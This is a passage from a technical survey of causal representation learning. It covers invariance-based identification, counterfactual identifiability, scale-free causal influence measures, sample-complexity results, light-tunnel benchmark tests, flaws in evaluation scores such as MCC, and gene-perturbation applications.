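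Yao and colleagues used the experimental protocol instead. The relation between what a frame shows and whether an ant is grooming should be the same in every video and at every position of the dish. They put a small classifier on top of the features of DINOv2, an existing image model, and trained it with V-REx, which adds a penalty on the variance of the error across environments:

$$\sum_k R_k + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_K),$$

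where $R_k$ is the error in environment $k$. They tried penalty strengths from 0 to 10,000, with 20 runs each. When the labels came from a subset of the videos, ordinary training gave a bias about as large as the true treatment effect. With $\lambda = 100$, the average bias fell to 20% of the effect. With much stronger penalties, the classifier became less accurate and the bias grew again.

This is a useful result on real data, but it provides little evidence for the recovery theorem. Nobody knows the true latent variables of an ant video, so the team could not check whether the classifier had recovered them. V-REx is also one of the four methods in the summary table without a recovery guarantee. An earlier comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method of this type consistently predicts better than ordinary training under new conditions. Yao and colleagues reply that they aimed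 for an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect, not accurate prediction.

### The case for keeping the levels

The framework requires the analyst to know already, "with minor exceptions" according to the first preprint, which observations share an invariance. Discovering these groups from pooled data remains an open direction. Analysts usually know the groups from an experiment. A biologist who switches off one gene has reason to expect that the genes upstream of it will not change, and the ant study's invariance came from the protocol of a randomized trial. Without a causal account, it is hard to explain why a property should stay the same or to predict when it will change.

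Some relations are stable across environments without being causal. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) gives the example of a hidden common cause present in every environment. If, in every hospital, wealthier patients are more likely to take a certain drug and also recover faster, the relation between drug and recovery is stable even if the drug does nothing.

Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, had already shown that a stable relation to one label is not enough to recover latent variables. In their model, the latent variables cause an observed label $Y$, and experimenters can set all of them to any values. The best predictor of $Y$ from the observations is then unique. But the predictor has two steps, unmixing the observations and applying the causal mechanism, and it stays the same if any invertible map is added after the first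 step and undone in the second. Assuming a linear mechanism barely helps. If $Y = V_1 + V_2$ plus noise, the label constrains only the sum, and the analyst would need about as many different labels as latent variables. Yao and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by requiring the representation to keep all the information in the block, which a single label does not ensure.

The levels also matter because they determine how strong an invariance the analyst can use. The same intervention on $V_2$ leaves $V_1$ unchanged case by case in matched pairs, but only in distribution in unpaired datasets, and only the pairs rule out $V_2 - V_1$. Invariance seems to better describe what multi-view and augmentation methods have in common, and those methods were never very causal. But it leaves out much of what the theorems for unpaired interventions rely on.

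### Later uses

Later papers have mostly adapted the idea rather than disputed it. Li and colleagues treat invariance as one of four kinds of causal constraint, alongside sparse mechanisms, context-dependent distributions and restrictions on the decoder. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) goes further by making the invariance of mechanisms the formal starting point of causal modelling. It gives each mechanism a symmetry and a range in which it holds. Ordinary interventions are then a special case, so the paper uses invariance to define causal relations rather than to replace them.

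Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*, extend the approach to recovering the causal graph among observed variables. They assume an acyclic graph, no hidden common causes, and mechanisms that stay fixed while the noise distributions change. Three sufficiently different environments then determine the graph, however many variables there are.

The running example shows how to tell cause from effect if $V_1$ and $V_2$ are observable. Suppose the noise variances are $(1,1)$ in the base environment and $(2,4)$ and $(4,2)$ in the other two. The analyst takes the log-ratio of the base density to each of the other densities and compares the slopes of the two log-ratios. Along $V_2$, one slope is always 1.5 times the other, whatever the value of $V_1$. Along $V_1$, the ratio of the slopes varies with $V_2$. Only a variable without children has a ratio that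 is independent of the other variables, so $V_2$ is the effect.

In simulations with 3,000 observations per environment, an algorithm based on this test found a causal order that ruled out about 10% of the true arrows for three variables and about 30% for 20 variables. Four methods that rely on observational data did no better than a random order. The result does not carry over to latent variables, because environments that change only the noise leave the spurious ICA solution in place.

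## Which causal questions a recovered model can answer

People usually recover latent variables to answer other questions, such as what a drug will do or why a patient got better. Some of these questions can't be answered even with a perfect recovery, partly because of the limits set by Pearl's levels and partly because the scale of latent variables is arbitrary.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

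*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level. For almost every structural causal model, some other model matches it on everything at the lower level but differs from it at the higher one. The exceptions have probability zero if one draws models at random from a smooth distribution.

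*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that without assumptions, observational data never determine all the effects of interventions. However, experiments do determine the counterfactuals in a few special models. In a system without noise, for example, every case is alike, so an experiment on one case shows what would have happened to another.

Researchers get around the theorem by making assumptions. Ibeling and Icard prove that observational and experimental data cannot verify any assumption strong enough to permit counterfactual inference in general, even with unlimited samples from every conceivable experiment and a known order in which the variables occur. Data may still refute such an assumption. For example, no trial can establish that a drug harms nobody, but if treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, the drug must harm someone.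 The proof covers variables with finitely or countably many values.

### Two models of a coin

Let $X$ be a fair coin that decides whether a patient takes a drug, and let $U$ be another fair coin, independent of $X$. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the patient recovers. In one model, $Y = U$. In a second model, $Y = X \text{ xor } U$, which is 1 when exactly one of the two coins is 1.

In both models, each of the four combinations of $X$ and $Y$ has probability 1/4. Setting $X$ to either value leaves $Y$ a fair coin, and setting $Y$ leaves $X$ a fair coin. The models therefore agree on all observational and interventional distributions. Consider a patient who did not receive the drug ($X = 0$) and did not recover ($Y = 0$). Both models imply $U = 0$. Had the patient received the drug, they would still not have recovered in the first model but would have recovered in the second. The drug does nothing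 in the first model, whereas in the second it cures half the patients and harms the other half.

Faithfulness would exclude the second model, because $X$ causes $Y$ there even though the two are independent. The problem remains in models that satisfy faithfulness. Suppose that 70% of patients recover with the drug and 40% without it. The drug might help 30% of patients and harm nobody, or it might help 60% and harm 30%. Both models have the same arrow from drug to recovery and predict the same trial results.

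If $X$ and $Y$ were latent, no number of unpaired datasets could separate the two coin models, since both models give the same distribution for every such dataset even when $X$ and $Y$ are visible. Matched pairs can separate them, because changing $X$ changes $Y$ in the same case only in the second model, but the way the experimenters choose the new values matters. If the second model is true and each intervention on $Y$ draws a fair coin, the spurious ICA solution, which puts $U$ in place of $Y$, fits every pair, as in the counterexample with two angles. If the coin instead shows 1 with probability 0.9, the new value of $U$ (the new $Y$ xor $X$) is 1 with probability 0.9 when $X = 0$ and 0.1 when $X = 1$, a dependence that a model without an arrow can't produce.

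### Answers that do not depend on the scale

Componentwise recovery identifies the variables and the graph, but not the scale on which each variable is measured. In the running example, where $V_2 = 2V_1 + U_2$, a learner might return $Z_1 = V_1^3$ and $Z_2 = -5V_2$. It can calculate that setting $Z_1$ to 27 gives $Z_2$ a mean of $-30$, but it cannot tell that $Z_1 = 27$ means $V_1 = 3$, or that a fall in $Z_2$ is a rise in $V_2$. For this reason, von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot predict the exact outcomes of interventions.

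The recovered model can still answer questions that don't depend on units. For example, it can predict what the photographs would look like if $V_1$ took the value it has in a particular photograph, because the rescaling cancels when the model turns its latent variables back into pixels. Percentiles are also preserved, except that they may be reversed. Setting $V_1$ to its 90th percentile moves the median of $V_2$ to the 87th percentile of its usual distribution, but the learner would find the 13th percentile for $Z_2$ because $Z_2$ decreases as $V_2$ increases.

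Von Kügelgen and colleagues look for a measure of causal strength that doesn't depend on the scale, and adopt one by Janzing and colleagues. The influence of $V_i$ on its child $V_j$ is

$$\mathfrak{C}_{i\to j} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_V \,\|\, P_V^{i\to j}\right) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_j(v_j \mid v_{\mathrm{pa}(j)})}{\int p_j(v_j \mid v_i', v_{\mathrm{pa}(j)\setminus\{i\}})\, p_i(v_i')\, dv_i'}\right].$$

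Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The distribution $P_V^{i\to j}$ comes from an intervention that cuts the arrow from $V_i$ to $V_j$ and feeds the mechanism of $V_j$ an independent copy of $V_i$. In the running example, cutting the arrow gives $V_2$ a normal distribution with variance 5 regardless of $V_1$. Under the original mechanism, $V_2$ has variance 1 given $V_1$, and the influence is $\tfrac12 \log 5 \approx 0.80$.

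They prove that relabelling and rescaling the variables leave this number unchanged. Rescaling $V_j$ multiplies the densities in the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Rescaling $V_i$ changes only the variable of integration. With $Z_2 = -5V_2$, for example, the variances become 25 and 125, and their ratio is still 5.

An analyst can therefore compare an arrow's strength in two laboratories without knowing any units. If the coefficient in the second laboratory is 1 instead of 2, the influence there is 0.35. But influence also depends on the variance of $V_1$, so a low value does not always mean a weak mechanism. If that variance were only 0.01, the influence would be 0.02 even with a coefficient of 2.

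The result also requires componentwise recovery. If a learner finds $V_2 + V_1$ instead of $V_2$, as can happen with soft interventions, the influence is 1.15, and in the spurious ICA solution it is 0. Li and colleagues state the general requirement that the remaining ambiguity must be small enough for the learned variables, or blocks of them, to keep a causal meaning consistent with interventions. Because the influence depends only on interventional distributions, it is zero in both coin models, even though the drug changes every patient's outcome in one of them.

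### When experiments do settle counterfactuals

*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) uses aspirin to illustrate the difficulty. In a simplified version of its example, a headache lasts $4\varepsilon/T$ hours after a dose of $T$ tablets, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. A rival model replaces $\varepsilon$ with $1/\varepsilon$ for doses below one tablet. If $\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon$ have the same distribution, the models agree on the results of every trial. If someone took two tablets and had a headache for four hours, twice the typical duration, then $\varepsilon = 2$. With half a tablet, the headache would have lasted 16 hours according to the first model and four according to the rival.

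Being able to compute the noise from the dose and the duration doesn't settle the question, because this is possible in both models. The rival model differs in that it reverses the effect of the noise at one tablet. If the outcome is a single number and more noise always raises it, whatever the values of the causes, then each case keeps its percentile when the causes change. In the running example, the case $(V_1, V_2) = (1, 1)$ has $U_2 = -1$, which puts it at the 16th percentile of $V_2$ among cases with $V_1 = 1$. With $V_1$ set to 3, it is at the 16th percentile of a normal distribution with mean 6 and variance 1, so $V_2 = 5$. The calculation uses only the two conditional distributions, not the equation.

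Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, describe a relation between models that is enough for agreement on every counterfactual. Two models with the same causal order are exogenously isomorphic if each noise term in one is an invertible function of the corresponding noise term in the other, $U_i' = h_i(U_i)$, and the distributions and mechanisms match after this translation:

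$$g_i'(v_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}, h_i(u_i)) = g_i(v_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}, u_i).$$

Replacing $U_2$ with its percentile, for example, changes the noise and the equation but not the model's predictions, so the analyst doesn't need to recover the original noise. Chen and Du prove that if the noise terms are independent, the causal order is known, and each variable responds to its noise in a consistent direction, the observational distribution determines the model up to exogenous isomorphism. Without the last condition, the others still determine all interventional distributions but not the counterfactuals.

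Montagna and Locatello show that data from the three environments that determine the causal graph among observed variables also determine each noise term up to rescaling. They don't need to assume a consistent direction because, as in the proof for matched pairs, a smooth invertible mechanism can't switch from one direction to the other. The rival model in the aspirin example switches only because its mechanism jumps at one tablet.

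To prove that counterfactuals then agree, Montagna and Locatello go through the variables in causal order. For a given case, if the first model infers noise $s_i$ for a variable, the second infers $h_i(s_i)$. A variable without parents gets the same value from both models after the intervention, because the second model undoes $h_i$ before using the noise. Its children then have the same parent values and equivalent noise, so they agree too, and so on down the graph. Montagna and Locatello warn that the result depends heavily on their assumptions of no cycles and no hidden common causes.

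These theorems assume that the causal variables are observable. If an analyst has recovered latent variables componentwise, the percentile argument still holds, because rescaling a variable either preserves its percentiles or reverses all of them. The model then predicts the correct counterfactual photograph, even though the units of the change remain unknown.

An analyst who is unsure about the graph can't expect a single answer. *CAFE* (2026) proves that, within its class of models, the graph and the observed distribution together determine each case's counterfactual outcome, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the graph. With observational data on the running example, the graph $V_1 \to V_2$ predicts $V_2 = 5$ when $V_1$ is set to 3 in the case $(1,1)$. The reversed graph fits the data equally well but predicts that $V_2$ stays at 1. Averaging the two predictions would give a value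 that neither graph predicts.

### Outcomes with several dimensions

Percentiles require an ordering, and neither images nor points in a plane have a natural one. Suppose the two coordinates of an object's position are independent standard normals at one setting of its causes, and have variances 1 and 5 and covariance 2 at another. Many maps carry the first distribution onto the second, and they imply different counterfactuals for an object that was at $(1, 0)$ under the first setting.

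| Rule for matching positions | Where the object would have been |
|---|---|
| Match percentiles of the first coordinate, then of the second given the first | (1, 2) |
| Match percentiles of the second coordinate, then of the first given the second | (0.45, 0) |
| Move the objects as little as possible on average (optimal transport) | (0.71, 0.71) |

Smoothness doesn't remove this ambiguity, since a rotation can vary smoothly with the causes. Chen and Du extend the monotone theory to vectors using the percentile rule with a fixed order of coordinates. That is reasonable when the coordinates have a known causal or temporal order, but pixels have no such order.

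*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) uses tools from optimal transport to address high-dimensional outcomes such as images. The researchers tested the theory on systems with known counterfactuals. On real images, their method did better on consistency checks that a sound counterfactual should pass.

The minimal-movement rule gives a unique answer, but observational and interventional data can't show that nature follows it. The rule also suits latent variables less well than percentiles do, because the scale of a latent variable is arbitrary and stretching one coordinate can change which movement is smallest. For images the scale is fixed, but it's hard to see why a physical process would minimise the change in pixel values.

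### Changing the domain instead of one variable

Some counterfactual questions can be answered without recovering the latent variables. *Towards Characterizing Domain Counterfactuals For Invertible Latent Causal Models* (2023) studies what an observation from one domain would have looked like had it come from another, such as how a scan from one hospital would have looked at a different hospital. The domains have different causal models over the same latent variables, and each model is invertible. The paper shows that answering this question is easier than recovering the latent variables and may take fewer assumptions.

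In the running example, let the coefficient be 2 in domain A and 1 in domain B. The case $(1, 1)$ from domain A has noise values $(1, -1)$, so in domain B it would have been $(1, 0)$. A learner that uses $W_2 = V_2 + V_1$ instead of $V_2$ has coefficients 3 in domain A and 2 in domain B. It represents the case as $(1, 2)$, finds the same noise, and predicts $(1, 1)$ in domain B, which again corresponds to $V_2 = 0$. Any invertible recoding of the latent variables cancels in this way if both domains share it, so the ambiguity that soft interventions leave in the latent variables does not affect these predictions.

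Fitting both domains is still not enough. A model with $V_2 = V_1 - U_2$ in domain B has the same distribution there, because $U_2$ is symmetric, but predicts $(1, 2)$. The analyst needs an assumption that ties the noise in one domain to the noise in the other, such as that it acts in the same direction in both. If the hospitals differ in both their scanners and their patients, the answer describes the combined effect of the two. To isolate the scanner's effect, the analyst would have to separate the latent variables.

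## Tests on finite samples and real systems (2024–2026)

The theorems so far hold for infinite data, when their assumptions are met and the learner always finds the best-fitting model. Since 2024, researchers have been working out how much data is needed to recover the latent variables, and testing the methods on systems that violate some of the assumptions.

### How many observations recovery takes

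Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues, in *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gave the first sample sizes for interventional data. They assume linear mixing, mechanisms of any smooth form, and one soft intervention per variable with unknown targets. Their algorithm estimates the score (the gradient of the log-density) in each interventional dataset and subtracts the observational score. It then averages the product of this difference with its own transpose, which gives one matrix per intervention. In the running example, $V_1 = U_1$ and $V_2 = 2V_1 + U_2$, raising the variance of $V_1$ to 4 and replacing $V_2$ with a fresh standard normal draw give

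$$R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.56 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If leaving out one intervention's matrix lowers the rank of the sum, that intervention's target has no children. Here the sum has rank two. Without $R_2$ the rank falls to one, so $V_2$ has no children. Without $R_1$ the rank stays at two, so $V_1$ has a child.

With finite data, sampling error turns the zeros into small numbers, so the algorithm treats every eigenvalue below a threshold as zero. This works only if the threshold lies above the estimation error and below the smallest nonzero true eigenvalue, here 0.56. If the experimenters had raised the variance of $V_1$ to only 1.1, that eigenvalue would be 0.008, and the analyst would need a far more precise estimate of the scores.

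The number of observations per dataset that is enough to recover the ancestor relations grows as $(\log \frac{1}{\delta})^4$, where $\delta$ is the probability of failure. For recovering the variables with an error of at most $\epsilon$, it grows as $(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta})^4$. Cutting the risk of a wrong graph from 10% to 1% therefore multiplies this sufficient number by 16, and so does halving the error in the variables. The constants depend on the numbers of latent variables and measurements and on unknown properties of the true model. The rates are for one kernel-based score estimator, so a better estimator might need less data.

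In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove a faster rate under stronger assumptions. They assume that mechanisms and mixing are both linear and that each intervention holds its targets constant. An intervention may have many targets, which the analyst need not know, but for any two variables, one dataset must target the first and not the second, and another must target the second and not the first. Six datasets are enough for 20 variables if each variable is targeted in a different set of three datasets. Single-node interventions would require 20 datasets.

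The proof works because observations vary only along the mixing matrix columns of untargeted variables. In the running example, holding $V_2$ at 0 puts all observations on a line, which gives the column for $V_1$. In larger systems, a variable's column is the only direction common to all datasets in which that variable was not targeted.

The graph requires two observational datasets in which the noise variances differ by a different factor for each variable. Suppose the variances are $(1,1)$ in one and $(2,4)$ in the other. Once the mixing is known, the analyst can compute the two latent covariance matrices,

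$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only two directions $t$, up to scale, give parallel vectors when multiplied by each of the two matrices. They are $(1, 0)$ and $(-2, 1)$, the coefficients in the formulas for $U_1$ and $U_2$, and the $-2$ gives the arrow and its strength. Noise changes alone would not rule out the spurious ICA solution, but the constant-value interventions already do so by fixing the mixing.

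Let $n$ be the total number of observations, $p$ the number of measurements, $d$ the number of latent variables, and $r$ the largest number of variables that any intervention leaves free. The typical error in a column of the mixing matrix is then at most a multiple of $\sqrt{r\log(pn)/n}$, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The estimated graph is exactly right, with probability at least $1 - 1/(pn)$, if every nonzero coefficient exceeds a multiple of

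$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2\log(pn)}{n}}.$$

With 20 latent variables, 5,000 measurements and 100,000 observations, this expression is 0.28, so even a large experiment may miss weak arrows. The multiple grows when columns of the mixing matrix are nearly parallel.

The rate for the mixing matrix looks pessimistic. The model has no measurement noise, so every observation in a dataset lies exactly in the subspace of the free variables, and as many observations as there are free variables are enough to determine that subspace. Sampling error does affect the graph estimate, because it compares two covariance matrices. Real instruments would add noise to both estimates, which the theorem doesn't cover.

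The estimator in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* does allow measurement noise, but it comes without a proven rate, and the analyst must already know the graph and the intervention targets. Mixing is linear, and the columns of the mixing matrix are perpendicular. The method improves a noisy reading $y$ of a latent variable with Tweedie's formula,

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid y] = y + \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dy}\log f(y),$$

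where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $f$ the density of the readings. If the variable and the noise both have variance 1, the readings have variance 2, the slope of the log-density is $-y/2$, and the best estimate is $y/2$. This shrinkage halves the mean squared error. The analyst can estimate the slope from the readings without knowing the distribution of the latent variable.

The causal graph helps to estimate these slopes because the method lets each slope depend only on the variable's own reading, its parents' readings, and whether the variable was a target. In simulations with a chain of four latent variables, 100 measurements and 2,000 observations per dataset, the method did best when given either the true graph or a graph with every arrow that the true causal order allows. Ignoring the intervention labels made it less accurate, and principal component analysis (PCA), which does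 no shrinkage, did worse still. Errors levelled off at about 200 observations per dataset, which is a modest number, but estimating the latent variables with a known graph is much easier than finding the graph.

### The light tunnel as a test

Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families on the light tunnel, whose three colour settings and two polarizer angles are known. They chose the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues for interventional data, the multi-view method of Yao and colleagues, and CITRIS for time series. They ran the original code with few changes and had help from the developers of the contrastive and multi-view methods.

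As a control, they built a noise-free synthetic copy of the tunnel. A small neural network, trained on 108,900 other tunnel pictures, produces a picture for any five settings, and physical formulas produce the sensor readings. If a method works on the copy but not on the tunnel, its assumptions about how the settings produce the data are probably wrong. If it fails on both, the training may be the problem. The table shows averages over five training runs.

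| Method | Score | Real tunnel | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC (best is 1) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive | Graph errors (best is 0) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | Average R² for the setting each group of coordinates should represent (best is 1) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² for any other setting (best is 0) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method, which learns by distinguishing interventional pictures from observational ones, nearly succeeded on the copy. The team drew as many arrows as the true graph has, so an error count of two means one arrow was misplaced or reversed. On real pictures, the five runs produced very different graphs. Trying 54 combinations of training settings didn't help, and average scores for recovering the variables stayed between 0.18 and 0.36.

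Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise. The theory behind the method can be extended to noise that is simply added to the picture, but the tunnel's noise changes in strength with the polarizer angles. Noise also makes interventions statistically harder to detect from the pictures. This explanation is plausible, but the copy also smooths out fine details of the reflections off the polarizer frames, which carry information about the individual angles. Adding realistic noise to the copy would show how much of the drop comes from noise alone.

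The team intervened by adding a constant to one setting at a time, but didn't say whether that setting still depended on the others. If it did, the interventions changed only the noise terms, and the theorem behind the method wouldn't guarantee the right graph even on the copy. In early trials the method also failed whenever the noise terms of the causal model had a nonzero mean, which depends on the choice of units.

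The multi-view method looks for what different measurements of the same case have in common. The views were the picture, which depends on all five settings; a group of current and light readings, which depend only on the colours; and one sensor for each angle. The researchers even specified which coordinates each pair of views should share.

The method recovered the colours from the picture and the light readings, although different colours can give similar readings, which violates an assumption of the theory. With the learning rate and batch size of the main experiment, the representation shared by the picture and the light readings predicted red, green and blue with an R² of 0.81, 0.70 and 0.88. The method should have done at least as well on the angles, since each angle sensor measures its angle almost perfectly, but the representation shared by the picture and an angle sensor predicted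 that angle with an R² of only 0.38. The representation of the colours predicted the second angle better, with an R² of 0.64, because the colour and angle settings depend on one another.

The method failed because the network that encodes the picture ignored the angles. When trained with labels, the same network recovered them with an R² of 0.993, so the pictures contain the information and the network can extract it. Gamella and colleagues suggest that colours are easy to find because a picture stores them in separate channels, while the angles affect the picture more subtly, but they stress that they formed this hypothesis after seeing the results. The method did about as badly on the copy, so noise can't be the main cause.

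CITRIS learned from a sequence of 80,000 time steps. Red and the first angle wandered at random, green followed red, and blue followed green. The second polarizer turned towards the first or away from it, depending on whether blue was brighter than red. In 70% of the steps, the computer also reset one setting to a random value, and CITRIS was given the identity of that setting. CITRIS failed equally on the tunnel and the copy, although a network trained with labels recovered the settings from these pictures with an R² of 0.914. The team skipped the original procedure's step of choosing the best model using the true settings, because real users don't have them. Scores during training suggested that this didn't matter. They couldn't find the cause of the failure, but they note that CITRIS has many parts that train together, so a failure in one can spoil the rest.

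Only the contrastive result is clear evidence of a wrong assumption about the images. For the multi-view method and CITRIS, the team suspects a mixture of wrong assumptions and poor training, and can't rule out the network design or the sample size as causes. Simple bugs are unlikely, because the team checked its set-up by reproducing experiments from the original papers.

The benchmark tests only the mixing, and it has other limits, most of which the team acknowledges. Passing it would not show that a method works elsewhere, but failing on such a simple system is a bad sign. The team chose methods partly by whether the code was available, so only one method represents each family. After publication, they discussed the paper with several people, including Francesco Locatello, who helped develop the multi-view method. They then clarified that different inputs to the tunnel always give different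 pictures and corrected a statement about the R² score.

The empirical Bayes estimator accounts for noise, but it assumes linear mixing and equally strong noise in every measurement, and neither assumption holds in the tunnel.

### What the scores measure

Even on simulated data, where the true variables are known, a method can score highly without recovering them. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores in *Who Guards the Guardians?* They constructed representations directly, without training any models, so they knew exactly how each one related to the true variables. They then checked whether each score distinguished perfect representations from scrambled ones. Each of the common scores failed in at least one setting.

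The MCC fails when the true variables are correlated, as causal variables usually are. For example, a representation might mix two variables with variance 1 as $Z_1 = V_1 + V_2$ and $Z_2 = V_1 + 2V_2$, so that neither coordinate is a causal variable.

| Correlation between $V_1$ and $V_2$ | Correlation of $Z_1$ with $V_1$ | Correlation of $Z_2$ with $V_2$ | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
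| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The representation is equally wrong in both rows, but most readers would think the score in the bottom row shows success. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of a typical mixed representation approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1, and the problem gets worse with more variables. MCC scores are therefore hard to compare between methods tested on data with different correlations.

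The MCC can also be high by chance when there are few observations, because each learned coordinate correlates slightly with each variable by accident and the MCC keeps the best matches. In one test, a representation made of random numbers scored 0.83 with only two observations per coordinate. For $m$ coordinates and $n$ observations, the chance level is roughly $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$. With 4,096 coordinates and 300 observations, that is about 0.24, so a chance score of 0.83 must come from a tiny sample. The contrastive method's MCC on the light tunnel came from five coordinates and thousands of pictures, so chance contributed almost nothing to it, but the correlation between the settings could have raised it.

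The R² of a linear prediction was the most robust of the common scores, and stayed near zero for random representations. But an invertible linear mixture of the true variables also scores 1, so R² suits theorems that guarantee recovery up to an affine map, not componentwise recovery.

The disentanglement score DCI-D measures whether each coordinate helps to predict only one variable. It can fall to nearly zero for a linear mixture that keeps all the information about the variables. Yet it was perfect for a representation that had lost nine of ten variables, because the remaining coordinate still predicted only one.

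Joshi and colleagues also ask which variables a learner should find. In an electrical circuit, temperature, resistance, current and voltage are all sensible variables, but resistance follows from temperature, and voltage follows from current and resistance, so a representation with only temperature and current loses no information. None of the scores reflected this when the redundant variable depended on two others. They recommend using far more observations than coordinates and reporting the score of a random representation next to the method's own. Their tests don't cover discrete variables or representations that contain randomness, and don't show how often these problems occur in real trained models.

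### Gene perturbations and other field data

In biology, nobody can compute these scores because the true latent variables are unknown. The most common application is Perturb-seq, which Moran and Aragam describe as combining single-cell RNA sequencing with CRISPR, a tool for editing or silencing chosen genes. It yields one dataset of untreated cells and one for each targeted gene. These datasets are unpaired and include interventions, as the interventional theorems assume. A latent variable would be a gene programme, a set of genes that act together. Microscope images of cells under different drugs or gene knockouts have the same structure.

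Researchers have mostly checked such models against what biologists already know. For example, Squires and colleagues looked for known cancer drivers in their graph of mutations, and Khemakhem and colleagues looked for anatomically impossible connections between brain regions. These checks can expose a bad model, but a graph can match a few known facts and still be wrong elsewhere.

Generating unseen combinations of interventions is a stricter test than reconstruction, because a model can often reconstruct a picture without having a separate coordinate for size or colour. In *Intervening to learn and compose causally disentangled representations*, Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) withhold certain combinations of interventions during training and then test whether the model can generate them. For instance, a model trained only on small red objects and big blue ones has to generate big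 red ones.

Markham and colleagues insert three extra layers in front of the decoder of an existing generative model. The middle layer holds one matrix for the observational data and one for each concept that experimenters can intervene on, and the model switches between these matrices during training. To generate a new combination, it applies the changes for several concepts at once. The team compares the generated samples with the withheld samples using the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets onto many lines and measures the distance between the two distributions along each. They report that the models could combine concepts in new ways on both simulated and real data.

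The model uses the total effect of each noise term on each concept, as in $V_2 = 2U_1 + U_2$, and the team states that it can't recover the causal graph. The test also provides little information about the graph. If experimenters set both $V_1$ and $V_2$ to new random values, the arrow between them doesn't affect the result, so a model with the arrow reversed would generate the same combination. Only arrows from targeted to untargeted concepts affect the outcome. A good score is therefore evidence that the model can change the concepts separately, which is enough for some applications.

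Geneticists can run the same test by silencing two genes in one cell and comparing the result with the prediction of a model trained on single perturbations. Zhang, Squires and colleagues applied their 2023 method for soft interventions to this problem.

Another option is to use real measurements as the latent variables and simulate only the mixing, the reverse of the light tunnel. The empirical Bayes study did this with a well-known dataset on 11 signalling proteins in human immune cells, measured under nine conditions. The researchers generated 100 noisy linear measurements from the protein levels and tried to recover the levels from them.

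Shrinkage roughly halved the median error compared with PCA, but there is little sign that causal knowledge contributed. The version that ignored which condition each cell came from was competitive with those that used this information. That version and the methods without shrinkage had the lowest median error for the mixing matrix. One reason the researchers offer is that only seven conditions had known targets, and these covered six of the 11 proteins because two acted on the same protein in different ways. Another is that the biologists' consensus graph is only an approximation, since it has no cycles and the real signalling network has feedback.
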